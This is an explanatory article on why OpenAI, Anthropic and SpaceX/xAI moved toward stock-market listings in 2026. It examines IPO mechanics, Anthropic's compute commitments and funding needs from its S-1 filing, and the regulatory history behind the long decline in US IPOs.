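# Why frontier AI developers turned to public markets in 2026

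## The claim and the companies it concerned

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid for their early growth with private money. Venture capital funds, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies could buy stakes in them, but ordinary investors could not. In 2026, two of the three reached the stock market through an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, and the third prepared for one and then held back. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange.

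Commentators had expected this and thought the reason was the price of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models.

### The argument before the listings

*AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*, published by the American news site Axios on 5 February 2026, makes the argument most plainly. Axios wrote that the AI race had become so expensive and competitive that even its strongest companies were "being pushed toward public markets", where they would have to disclose their strategies and risks publicly. The article makes this causal claim in one sentence and is mostly about the companies' products, quarrels and legal troubles. The main figure it gives for the cost of the race is OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of long-term obligations.

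The Economist had argued the point earlier and more fully in *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*. The article dates from December 2025, since it treats a jump in Elon Musk's fortune on 15 December as fresh news and a 2026 listing of SpaceX, his rocket company, as something for "next year". It argues, roughly, that the companies needed more and more capital while the pool of private capital had stopped growing. In each private funding round they asked a small number of backers for larger sums, and those backers might at some point decide that they had too much riding on one company. The stock market is much bigger and spreads the risk over far more people, but its investors are also choosier. The companies could therefore stay private and risk running out of the capital they needed to stay ahead, or list before they were profitable and risk investors losing patience.

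The Economist cited Uber as a precedent for investors' impatience. Uber was still making losses when it listed in 2019, and its shares took four years, and a turn to positive cash flow, to rise reliably above the IPO price. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Alibaba and Saudi Aramco, which had held the records for the largest listings in America and the world respectively, were solidly profitable when they sold their shares.

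O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI*, reported that Anthropic had raised another $30 billion from private investors, at more than twice the valuation The Economist had given two months before. Private investors had not run out of money yet, but this doesn't refute the worry about private capital, which was about what would happen as the sums kept growing.

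### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in February 2026

OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and set off the commercial boom in AI. Axios classed OpenAI as mostly a consumer business. The company offered ChatGPT free to build a mass audience and planned to show that audience advertisements. Its private valuation was $500 billion in February 2026.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, among them its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses and software developers, many of whom came for its programming tool, Claude Code. The February funding round valued the company at $380 billion post-money, meaning the figure includes the cash investors had just put in. Anthropic was still losing money, though O'Brien reported that it was on track for $14 billion in sales over the following year.

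xAI is harder to set beside the other two. Musk's AI company makes the chatbot Grok, which he offers to consumers through his social network X, among other routes. By the time Axios wrote, it had agreed to merge into SpaceX. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Handelsbanken's *Starships and unicorns*, a commentary from the Swedish bank, which also put xAI's 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion. Anyone who wanted to own a piece of xAI would therefore have to buy a rocket and satellite company with an AI business attached.

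### How an IPO works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, using a document called the S-1. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, the risks that management sees and the planned use of the money. A company of this size must also include three years of audited accounts. SEC staff read the document and send back comments, and the company often revises it. The staff check the disclosure but, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, do not assess whether the shares are worth buying.

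Since 2017, SEC staff have reviewed draft S-1s from any company confidentially. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires the company to publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to large investors. KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* explains that this requirement survived a later loosening of the procedure. Until the company publishes these documents, the public sees no accounts, and the company can stop without ever showing any. A confidential filing is therefore weak evidence that a company has decided to list. OpenAI's short notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), says that the company had not chosen a date and that filing "gives us the option to go public sooner".

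To set the price, investment banks acting as underwriters then ask investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. Most companies publish a price range first and use the order book to settle on a final figure. SpaceX instead proposed a single price of $135 a share from the start. Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, wrote in *SpaceX sets terms for record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) that this suggested SpaceX might already have large buyers lined up.

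To see where the money goes, suppose a company has 80 million shares and its founder owns half of them. The company issues 20 million new shares in its IPO at $10 each, and an early investor sells 5 million of her own shares in the same offering.

- The public pays $250 million for 25 million shares.
- The company receives $200 million, for the new shares. These are primary shares.
- The early investor receives $50 million, for her old ones. These are secondary shares, and none of that money reaches the company.
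- There are now 100 million shares, so at $10 each the company is worth $1 billion, including the $200 million it has just raised.

The founder still has 40 million shares, but they now make up 40% of the company instead of 50%, which is called dilution. He has lost no money at this price, because half of an $800 million company and 40% of a $1 billion company are both worth $400 million. But he now has a smaller share of the votes and of any later gains. A lower price would dilute his stake further. At $5 a share, the company would have to issue 40 million new shares to raise the same $200 million, and his stake would fall to a third. A company therefore has good reason to sell shares while investors are keen, whether or not it needs the cash that month.

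Valuations can differ depending on whether they count employees' stock options. If employees of this company also hold options on 10 million shares, its fully diluted valuation, which includes those shares, is $1.1 billion at the same $10 price.

The split between primary and secondary shares matters to the argument about compute because only the sale of primary shares raises money for the company to spend on it. If existing holders had sold all 25 million shares, the company would have listed without raising any money. Anthropic's own offering was almost entirely primary. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares and that existing holders were selling the other 24 million. At $83 a share, that is roughly $79 billion for the company, before fees, and $2 billion for the holders.

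After the IPO, the company must publish accounts every quarter. Employees and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for a period, typically 180 days, so only a small part of the company trades at first. Many founders keep control through multi-class shares, some of which carry far more votes than others. The SEC's bulletin warns that this may leave public shareholders with little or no influence over the company.

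### Three claims in one

By December 2026 the predictions had largely come true. SpaceX, which includes xAI, began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June after raising about $75 billion (Michigan Public, 2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 in June, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with AI safety, and that the company felt no pressure to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

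Two listings out of three is a respectable score for a forecast. It is much weaker support for the explanation that came with the forecast, since companies list for all sorts of reasons. "Pushed toward public markets" bundles together claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The companies needed more money than their businesses brought in.
2. Private sources could not supply it.
3. Public investors would discipline how the companies used it.

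The third version of the claim, that public markets will discipline the companies, is a little stronger than anything Axios wrote. Axios predicted scrutiny, and The Economist predicted impatience. Discipline is the version worth testing because scrutiny matters to the AI race only if it changes what the companies do.

Comparing what a company has promised to pay each year with the cash it holds and the cash its customers bring in shows whether it has a shortfall, but much of that shortfall came from commitments the companies chose to make. A developer that signs a ten-year contract for data centres needs the money afterwards, but it did not have to sign. The Economist wrote of the capital needed "to stay ahead", which is need relative to rivals who were raising and spending money for the same reason, so a company might have had enough to survive but too little to keep its place.

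The argument is weakest on private supply. Taken literally, the claim that private markets "could not supply" the capital looks false for the first half of 2026. The Economist itself granted that none of the companies had struggled to attract private backers. Angelo Bochanis, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told O'Brien in February that private markets had been "throwing dozens of billions of dollars at these companies". The investment continued, with a March funding round valuing OpenAI at $852 billion and one in May valuing Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

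A more careful version of the claim is that the developers went public because the stock market offered more money, or easier terms, than private backers would. A valuation records what the latest investors paid for a slice of the company, and it is a poor guide to how much more they would buy. Private money might also keep coming but with stricter conditions. City AM's *OpenAI, SpaceX, Anthropic* argued that even firms that could raise private capital at enormous valuations had to secure financing on terms that did not grow steadily more restrictive. This version is more plausible, but it is much less like being pushed. Evidence for a real push would be a funding round that fell short, or lenders who asked for harsher terms. The stock market's own capacity was not certain either, and by 1 June The Economist had published *Can the stockmarket swallow Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI?* (2026).

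Some motives for listing have little to do with a shortage of money. Early investors want to turn their stakes into cash. Bochanis thought the first company to list would improve its public image and have a chance to raise even more. A company with plenty of money might list for either reason, and to outsiders its IPO would look much the same as one by a company that had no other way to raise enough money.

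Shareholders can discipline a company in three ways. They can read the accounts and complain. They can sell, which lowers the share price and makes the next share sale more dilutive, as in the example above. Or they can vote, unless multi-class shares have left them too few votes to matter. Bochanis was referring to selling when he warned that "a single earnings report could tank a stock". A falling price by itself shows only that investors now think the company is worth less. It counts as discipline only if the company spends less, or spends differently, because of it.

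It was not obvious beforehand that investors would be strict. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Plan Puts $2.9 Trillion of Listings On The Table* (2025) predicted that they would be "very" eager to buy into companies with controversial leaders, swollen valuations and little or no profit. If Bloomberg was right, The Economist's dilemma is much weaker, and so is the idea that companies were pushed into listing. A listing is a sign of financial need only to the extent that the company would rather have avoided it, and founders have much less reason to avoid one if they can sell shares to eager buyers and still keep control.

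## What the AI race costs and when the bills fall due

The best evidence on how much money the developers needed for compute, and when, comes from Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026), published on 26 October, and the amendments filed on 2 and 10 November describe many of its compute contracts supplier by supplier. OpenAI's draft is still confidential, and SpaceX owns data centres and rents some out, including to Anthropic.

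### Where the money goes

A developer uses compute mainly to train models and to serve customers. Training a new model means running thousands of chips for weeks or months on enormous amounts of data, and the developer pays for this before the model has earned anything. Serving customers means running the finished model for every request, so this cost grows with use.

In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, which did not cover the compute and infrastructure spending.

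In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion exceeded its compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If all of that went on compute, the other $6.5 billion or so, nearly three-quarters of compute costs, went mostly on training and research. This split is rough. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is more than Anthropic's total compute costs for the period, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

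Anthropic's spending on compute has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the S-1. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that the figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. Anthropic explained that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That purchase made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

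This price difference is one reason developers reserve compute years ahead, and another is that they might not get the compute otherwise. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue the capacity would produce, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company may lose customers to competitors if it reserves too little, and it may not have the revenue to pay if it reserves too much.

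### The cost of a gigawatt

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Parekh (2026) put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion or more, including chips, buildings, power and networking. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). For a $50 billion site, these estimates imply about $40 billion for chips and equipment and $10 billion for the building and its power supply.

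Electricity is a comparatively small running cost. Using a gigawatt continuously for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, or about $600 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Chips cost far more per year because they wear out or become outdated. If the equipment lasts five years, $40 billion of it costs $8 billion a year. Adding electricity and the cost of the building, spread over twenty years, brings the owner's cost to roughly $9 billion a year per gigawatt, before interest, staff and profit.

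Renting computing capacity at short notice can cost several times as much as owning it. Under the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic had earlier said that SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre had over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. At the same power per chip, 325,000 chips would draw about 0.44 gigawatts, so the rent would be about $34 billion a year per gigawatt. The actual figure is probably lower, since newer chips tend to draw more power each. Even if every chip drew twice as much, the rent would be about $17 billion a year per gigawatt, nearly double the owner's cost.

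Dividing a deal's announced price by its announced capacity can also make compute look cheaper than it is. In April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That is $20 billion per gigawatt for a decade's use, less than half of what a gigawatt costs to build. Amazon is unlikely to be renting at such a loss, so probably either the $100 billion is a minimum and Anthropic will pay more if it takes all 5 gigawatts, or much of the capacity will arrive late in the decade.

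### Renting instead of owning

A developer that wants to own a one-gigawatt data centre must spend roughly $50 billion before the first customer uses it. This is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. If a developer rents instead, its supplier pays for construction, and the developer signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy or rent compute in future years. The developer must usually pay for some or all of that compute even if it goes unused.

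Anthropic has mostly rented its data centres. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, so low that Tully did "a double take". Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, therefore left out most of the investment in those data centres, which was made by suppliers to whom Anthropic had promised rent.

The company is now trying something in between, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips for five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion without interest, while Almazora gives $161.2 billion for equipment leases through the chip company Broadcom. These are probably the same leases, because paying off $125.2 billion at 9% interest in five equal yearly payments would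 cost almost exactly $161.2 billion.

Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. The interest is again 9%, and it is added to the debt instead of being payable in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A dollar of rent put off for five years therefore becomes $1.54 of debt.

### What Anthropic has signed

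Anthropic must spend a minimum amount with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, however much capacity it uses. If it spends less with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem, though it can also drop any Microsoft capacity that never arrives (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The amounts for these three suppliers in the table below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Nscale and Lambda, further down, are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

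| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Default only |
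| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86bn | Multi-year | Much of it depends on the suppliers getting sites |
| AMD | Over $20bn | Multi-year | Conditions on price, financing and capacity |

Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, spread evenly, come to about $34 billion a year. The Broadcom leases would add about $32 billion a year once all of them are running. That would bring Anthropic's more or less unavoidable payments to these four suppliers to about $66 billion a year, roughly twice its annualized revenue in early 2026.

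Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is very different. According to the passage of SpaceX's S-1 that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus added an initial three months in which neither could give notice. Over the full term, Anthropic would have paid about $45 billion. The companies then kept enlarging the deal, which was worth up to $84.5 billion in a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In the October version, the total was up to $120.5 billion, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026.

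But Anthropic doesn't have to pay most of this. It can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, and could be out of both by the end of May 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If it left as early as possible, it would pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from December onwards, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements. SpaceX can leave on the same notice, and Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

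### Why the published totals differ

News reports in autumn 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because most counted different things and Anthropic was still signing contracts. The two highest totals come from the November amendments. Radar Digital covered the first amendment in *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

| Total | Source | What it includes |
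|---|---|---|
| $441bn | Tully | The 70% of $630bn in contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $518bn | Almazora | Six suppliers in the September draft, including SpaceX |
| $542–567bn | Forlini | $417bn of contracts, plus $125–150bn estimated for later capacity |
| Up to $750bn | Kahn, Parekh | Cloud contracts, chip leases and, in Parekh's version, up to $150bn still under negotiation |
| About $800bn | Parekh | Amounts for each compute partner in the public S-1 |
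| $895.4bn | Radar Digital | All purchase commitments and leases, including sites not yet open |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes | The same measure, as of the 10 November amendment |

The $518 billion is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceX and $20 billion for AMD. Without the SpaceX and AMD contracts, it falls to $414 billion, which matches Almazora's statement that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total whatever happens. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but it must be a total of several contracts, because it covers "various providers" and terms of one to twenty years.

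Long data-centre leases probably explain much of the increase from about $800 billion to $895.4 billion. Anthropic's payments run until 2045, but the last of the big cloud contracts ends in 2036, so the final years must include other commitments, most likely those leases. The list of named suppliers is also incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Adding it Up* (2026) that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that its prospectus never mentions.

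Anthropic does not owe the larger totals today, though they are not simply exaggerations of the $441 billion. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or comes with a right to terminate, which leaves about $682 billion. The $895.4 billion also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, including one for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031. Adding those payments would bring the headline total above $1 trillion.

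### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In February, Axios put OpenAI's long-term obligations at $1.4 trillion, enough to build 28 gigawatts of data centres at $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI has not published an S-1, so no public schedule separates its minimum payments from its options and plans.

The accounts of OpenAI's suppliers give a rough idea of how much it had signed contracts for. Cloud companies report a backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had a combined backlog of $2 trillion, about half of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Anthropic's share was roughly $330 billion, based on the article's figures of $200 billion for Google, $100 billion for Amazon and $30 billion for Microsoft. That leaves around $670 billion for OpenAI,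 or nearer $770 billion if the backlog predated Anthropic's April deal with Amazon.

Only about half of the $1.4 trillion appeared as contracts with the four big cloud companies. The rest must have been contracts with other suppliers or plans that OpenAI could still drop. Outsiders can't tell how much belonged to each group, so $1.4 trillion is a poor guide to what OpenAI would need to raise in any particular year.

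The Decoder's article, for example, put Anthropic's Google spending at $200 billion over five years, while Anthropic's S-1 lists a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner points out that the two numbers may not cover the same agreements, so the filing doesn't necessarily correct the report. But an investor working out Anthropic's yearly bill would have got $40 billion from the article and about $16 billion from the filing.

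### When Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's total covers nearly twenty years, so it is a poor guide to how much cash the company needs in 2027 or 2029. EconoTimes gives enough dates to divide the total into periods. The figures in the last column are calculated by division.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
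| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

The years just before 2031 are thus the heaviest and also the least certain. In the 2 November amendment, only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion that was conditional or terminable was due in the first twelve months. If the rest were all due by the end of 2030 and none of those contracts went ahead, the average for the middle period would drop from $117 billion to about $53 billion a year. That is an extreme case, but it indicates how much of the spending depends on whether suppliers can build what they have promised.

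The table of obligations in Anthropic's filing understates the company's future payments. It lists $29.2 billion of longer-term payments in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but leaves out leases that have not yet begun and contracts signed after September.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

The money a developer needs from investors and lenders in a given year is:

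outside money needed = compute payments + capital expenditure + other costs − cash from customers

If the result is negative, the company can fund itself. Rent for chips or data centres counts as compute payments, and capital expenditure includes only what the company buys for itself. The formula gives the money needed during the year, some of which the company may already have from earlier funding rounds.

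Anthropic's spending in the twelve months to September 2027 can be estimated at $91.7 billion. This includes $70.7 billion in compute commitments, about $1 billion in capital expenditure at the pace of early 2026, and about $20 billion in other costs. The estimate of other costs is based on the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15% on revenue of $17 billion. That implies costs of about $14.4 billion, excluding share-based pay and some other items. Compute made up $9.9 billion of this, which leaves about $4.5 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year, rounded up to $20 billion to allow for some hiring.

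Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, a pace of $32.6 billion a year. To cover the compute commitments alone in the year to September 2027, revenue has to grow by 117% from that pace, and to cover everything it has to grow by 181%. These are annual growth rates because the midpoints of the two periods are twelve months apart.

The table shows what happens at other rates, assuming customers pay promptly. Two rows use projections by Cape Fear Advisors for the same twelve months. In one projection growth slows, and in the other revenue keeps growing by 47% every quarter, as it did in the third.

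| Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Growth on first-half pace | Revenue | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 100% | $65.2bn | $26.5bn |
| Stays at its third-quarter level | 108% | $67.8bn | $23.9bn |
| Follows the slowdown path | 151% | $81.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Just covers costs | 181% | $91.7bn | None |
| Keeps its third-quarter growth rate | 494% | $193.6bn | None |

Growth of 181% would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. By the third quarter, revenue was already running at twice its first-half pace. If it had stopped growing then, the shortfall would have been about $24 billion, well within the $132 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments.

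The example makes Anthropic's finances look stronger than they would be, because the $70.7 billion covers only commitments the company had already signed. If demand grew fast, Anthropic would want more compute to serve it, some of it at short-term prices. It would then spend much of the apparent surplus on chips, especially in the last row.

The later years would be harder to fund. If other costs doubled to $40 billion, Anthropic would need about $158 billion in an average year between October 2027 and December 2030. To cover that, its revenue would have to grow about 36% a year from its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year until the middle of that period, in 2029. With 20% growth, it would be about $46 billion short that year. With no growth, it would be $90 billion short, and one such year would use up most of the cash it held in September 2026. Any need for outside money in 2026 was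 therefore mainly a need to prepare for the end of the decade, and its size depended on growth rates that nobody could know.

### Long contracts with suppliers, short ones with customers

The growth rates matter so much because Anthropic must pay fixed bills out of revenue that can vary, a mismatch Kahn stressed. About $13.1 billion of the company's first-half revenue, or 80%, came from business customers who pay by usage. Many of them can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. As of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than a sixth of the compute payments due in the year to September 2027.

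If Anthropic reached the $91.7 billion in revenue at which it breaks even, and customers then spent 20% less, perhaps because a rival had cut its prices, its revenue would fall by $18.3 billion. If it could also cut its compute payments by 20%, it would save $14.1 billion and need only about $4 billion in outside funding. Under minimum-spending contracts, it would save nothing and need the full $18.3 billion.

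A few customers could start a fall like that. Two customers supplied about a fifth of first-half revenue, and Parekh wrote in October that some large customers, including Microsoft and Meta, had already cut their spending on Claude. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had violated its usage policy, and it might not want to keep that revenue.

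Anthropic has some protection. It offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Amodei has said that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. It could also end its SpaceX contract, which costs $3.1 billion a month. That would save about $37 billion a year, more than enough to absorb the 20% fall in the example, but only after the notice period and only if Anthropic could do without the chips. Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would give up this contract first, because it is expensive and easy to leave.

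Anthropic also has some protection if suppliers never deliver the capacity, because it can then cancel parts of its contracts. Parekh counted at least 47 large American data centre projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. But cancelling does little for a developer with a growing number of customers. It would have to find other compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and by then SpaceX could have given notice too.

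## Why large companies had stayed private for so long

A fast-growing company with costs as high as Anthropic's would once have listed on the stock market early. Until a little over a decade ago, The Economist wrote, listing was the obvious choice for an ambitious business because it brought cash and prestige. It also let employees and early investors sell their shares, gave the company a public valuation and a way to pay for acquisitions, and made its shares available to small investors and index funds. By 2025, large private companies could get most of these benefits without listing.

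### Fewer companies listed, and they were older

*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) reports an average of about 400 American IPOs a year from 1990 to 1998 and 113 a year from 2001 to 2025. The median company was 9 years old when it listed in the first period, 5 in the dot-com boom of 1999 and 2000, and 11 from 2001 to 2025. *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the number of companies on American exchanges peaked in 1996 and had roughly halved by 2012. The table combines the two sets of figures.

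| Year | IPOs | Median age at IPO | Listed US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 677 | 8 | 8,025 |
| 2012 | 93 | 12 | 4,102 |
| 2021 | 311 | 11 | 4,773 |
| 2023 | 54 | 10 | 4,315 |

The brief recovery in 2021 came partly from special-purpose acquisition companies, which are shell companies that list first and then merge with a private business.

Doidge and colleagues call the American shortfall a "listing gap". They estimate how many listed companies a country should have, given its income per head and how well its laws protect shareholders, and subtract the number it has. By this measure the United States was missing 7,162 listed companies in 2023, more than the number it had. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the model explains only about half of the variation in the data. But the decline is clear without the model, since the United States went from 29.8 listed companies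 per million people in 1996 to 12.9 in 2023, when other developed countries averaged 24.5.

Startups staying private explain only part of the decline in U.S. listed companies, because the number also falls when one listed company buys another. In *The U.S. listing gap*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2017) attributed 54% of the gap to the low number of new listings and 46% to a high rate of delisting, which they explained by acquisitions.

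The Economist put the age of the typical company at its IPO at 16, while Ritter put it at 12 for 2025. The two probably count different sets of companies. Ritter subtracts the year of founding from the year of listing. By that method, SpaceX stayed private for a very long time, until it was 24, but Anthropic listed at 5, as young as the median company of the dot-com boom. Anthropic differed from earlier listings in how large it had become on private money. Its losses would not have been unusual for a new listing, since only 24% of the technology companies that went public in 2025 were profitable.

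### How the law made private money easier to raise

A company can sell shares privately without registering the sale with the SEC if it sells only to certain kinds of investor. Until 1996, it still had to follow the separate rules, known as blue-sky laws, of every state where one of those investors lived. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2018) explains that the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of October 1996 lifted these state rules for private sales to "accredited investors". Accredited investors are institutions and fairly wealthy individuals, such as people with an income above $200,000.

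The Act also helped the funds that invest in startups. Previously, a venture capital fund with more than 100 investors had to register in much the same way as a mutual fund, disclose its holdings regularly and limit its borrowing. Since the Act, a fund can have more than 100 investors without registering if every investor is a "qualified purchaser". The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020) defines qualified purchasers as individuals with at least $5 million in investments and institutions with at least $25 million.

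Private companies also faced a limit on their number of shareholders. A company that reached 500 had to register with the SEC and report publicly, even if it had never sold a share to the public. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 and excluded employees who had received their shares as pay. Startups could then pay thousands of employees partly in shares without moving closer to compulsory disclosure.

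The number of listed companies had already halved by the time the JOBS Act passed, so the Act cannot have caused that fall. It made some IPOs easier, and Doidge and colleagues think this is probably why the number rose in 2014. The Act mattered to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX because it let private companies grow much larger before they had to publish accounts.

### How much the 1996 law explains

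The 1996 Act passed the same year American listings peaked, which suggests a link but could be a coincidence. Ewens and Farre-Mensa tested the Act's effect by comparing late-stage startups (those raising at least their third main round of venture capital) with early-stage ones between 1994 and 1998. Late-stage startups need larger sums from more investors, so the Act should have helped them more. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in venture funding, would not change the difference between them.

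They found that:

- The chance that a funding round included an investor from another state rose by 4.5 percentage points more for late-stage startups than for early-stage ones.
- The chance of raising a large round, meaning one in the top quarter by size, rose by 6.2 points more.
- Funds that invested in late-stage startups grew about 43% more than funds that invested in early-stage ones.

The effect on out-of-state investors appeared only in states that had not already tried to align their blue-sky laws with those of other states, as one would expect if blue-sky laws had been the obstacle. The effect disappeared when Ewens and Farre-Mensa, as a check, dated the Act one or two years earlier. It remained when they left out information technology startups, which the internet boom might have helped anyway.

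This is good evidence that the Act made private money easier to raise, but weaker evidence that it caused the decline in IPOs. According to the NBER summary, 26% of the startups first funded in 1994 went public, compared with 2% to 3% of those first funded in 2000 or later. Over roughly the same period, the private capital raised each year by startups at least four years old grew from $1.3 billion to $33 billion. But a startup funded in 1994 reached the usual age for an IPO in about 1998, when the dot-com boom was getting under way, and one funded in 2000 reached it well after the crash. The IPO rate would therefore probably have fallen a good deal even without the Act.

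A more useful comparison for the AI companies is with startups that raised more than $150 million over seven years. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that 83% of those first funded before 1997 did so by going public, compared with 42% of those first funded later. By the 2000s, then, needing a lot of money was no longer a strong reason to list. Even so, in the published version of their paper, Ewens and Farre-Mensa call the Act only "one of a number of factors".

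### Disclosure, acquisitions and control

The rising cost of being public, a popular rival explanation, doesn't fit the timing very well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened public companies' accounting rules in 2002, but Ritter's figures show that IPOs had already fallen from 677 in 1996 to 283 in 1998. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz also concluded in 2013 that IPOs of small companies were abnormally rare even before the regulations of the early 2000s. Besides, legal and audit fees would be trivial for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a company has more reason to worry about revealing its costs and contracts to competitors, which Anthropic eventually did in its S-1.

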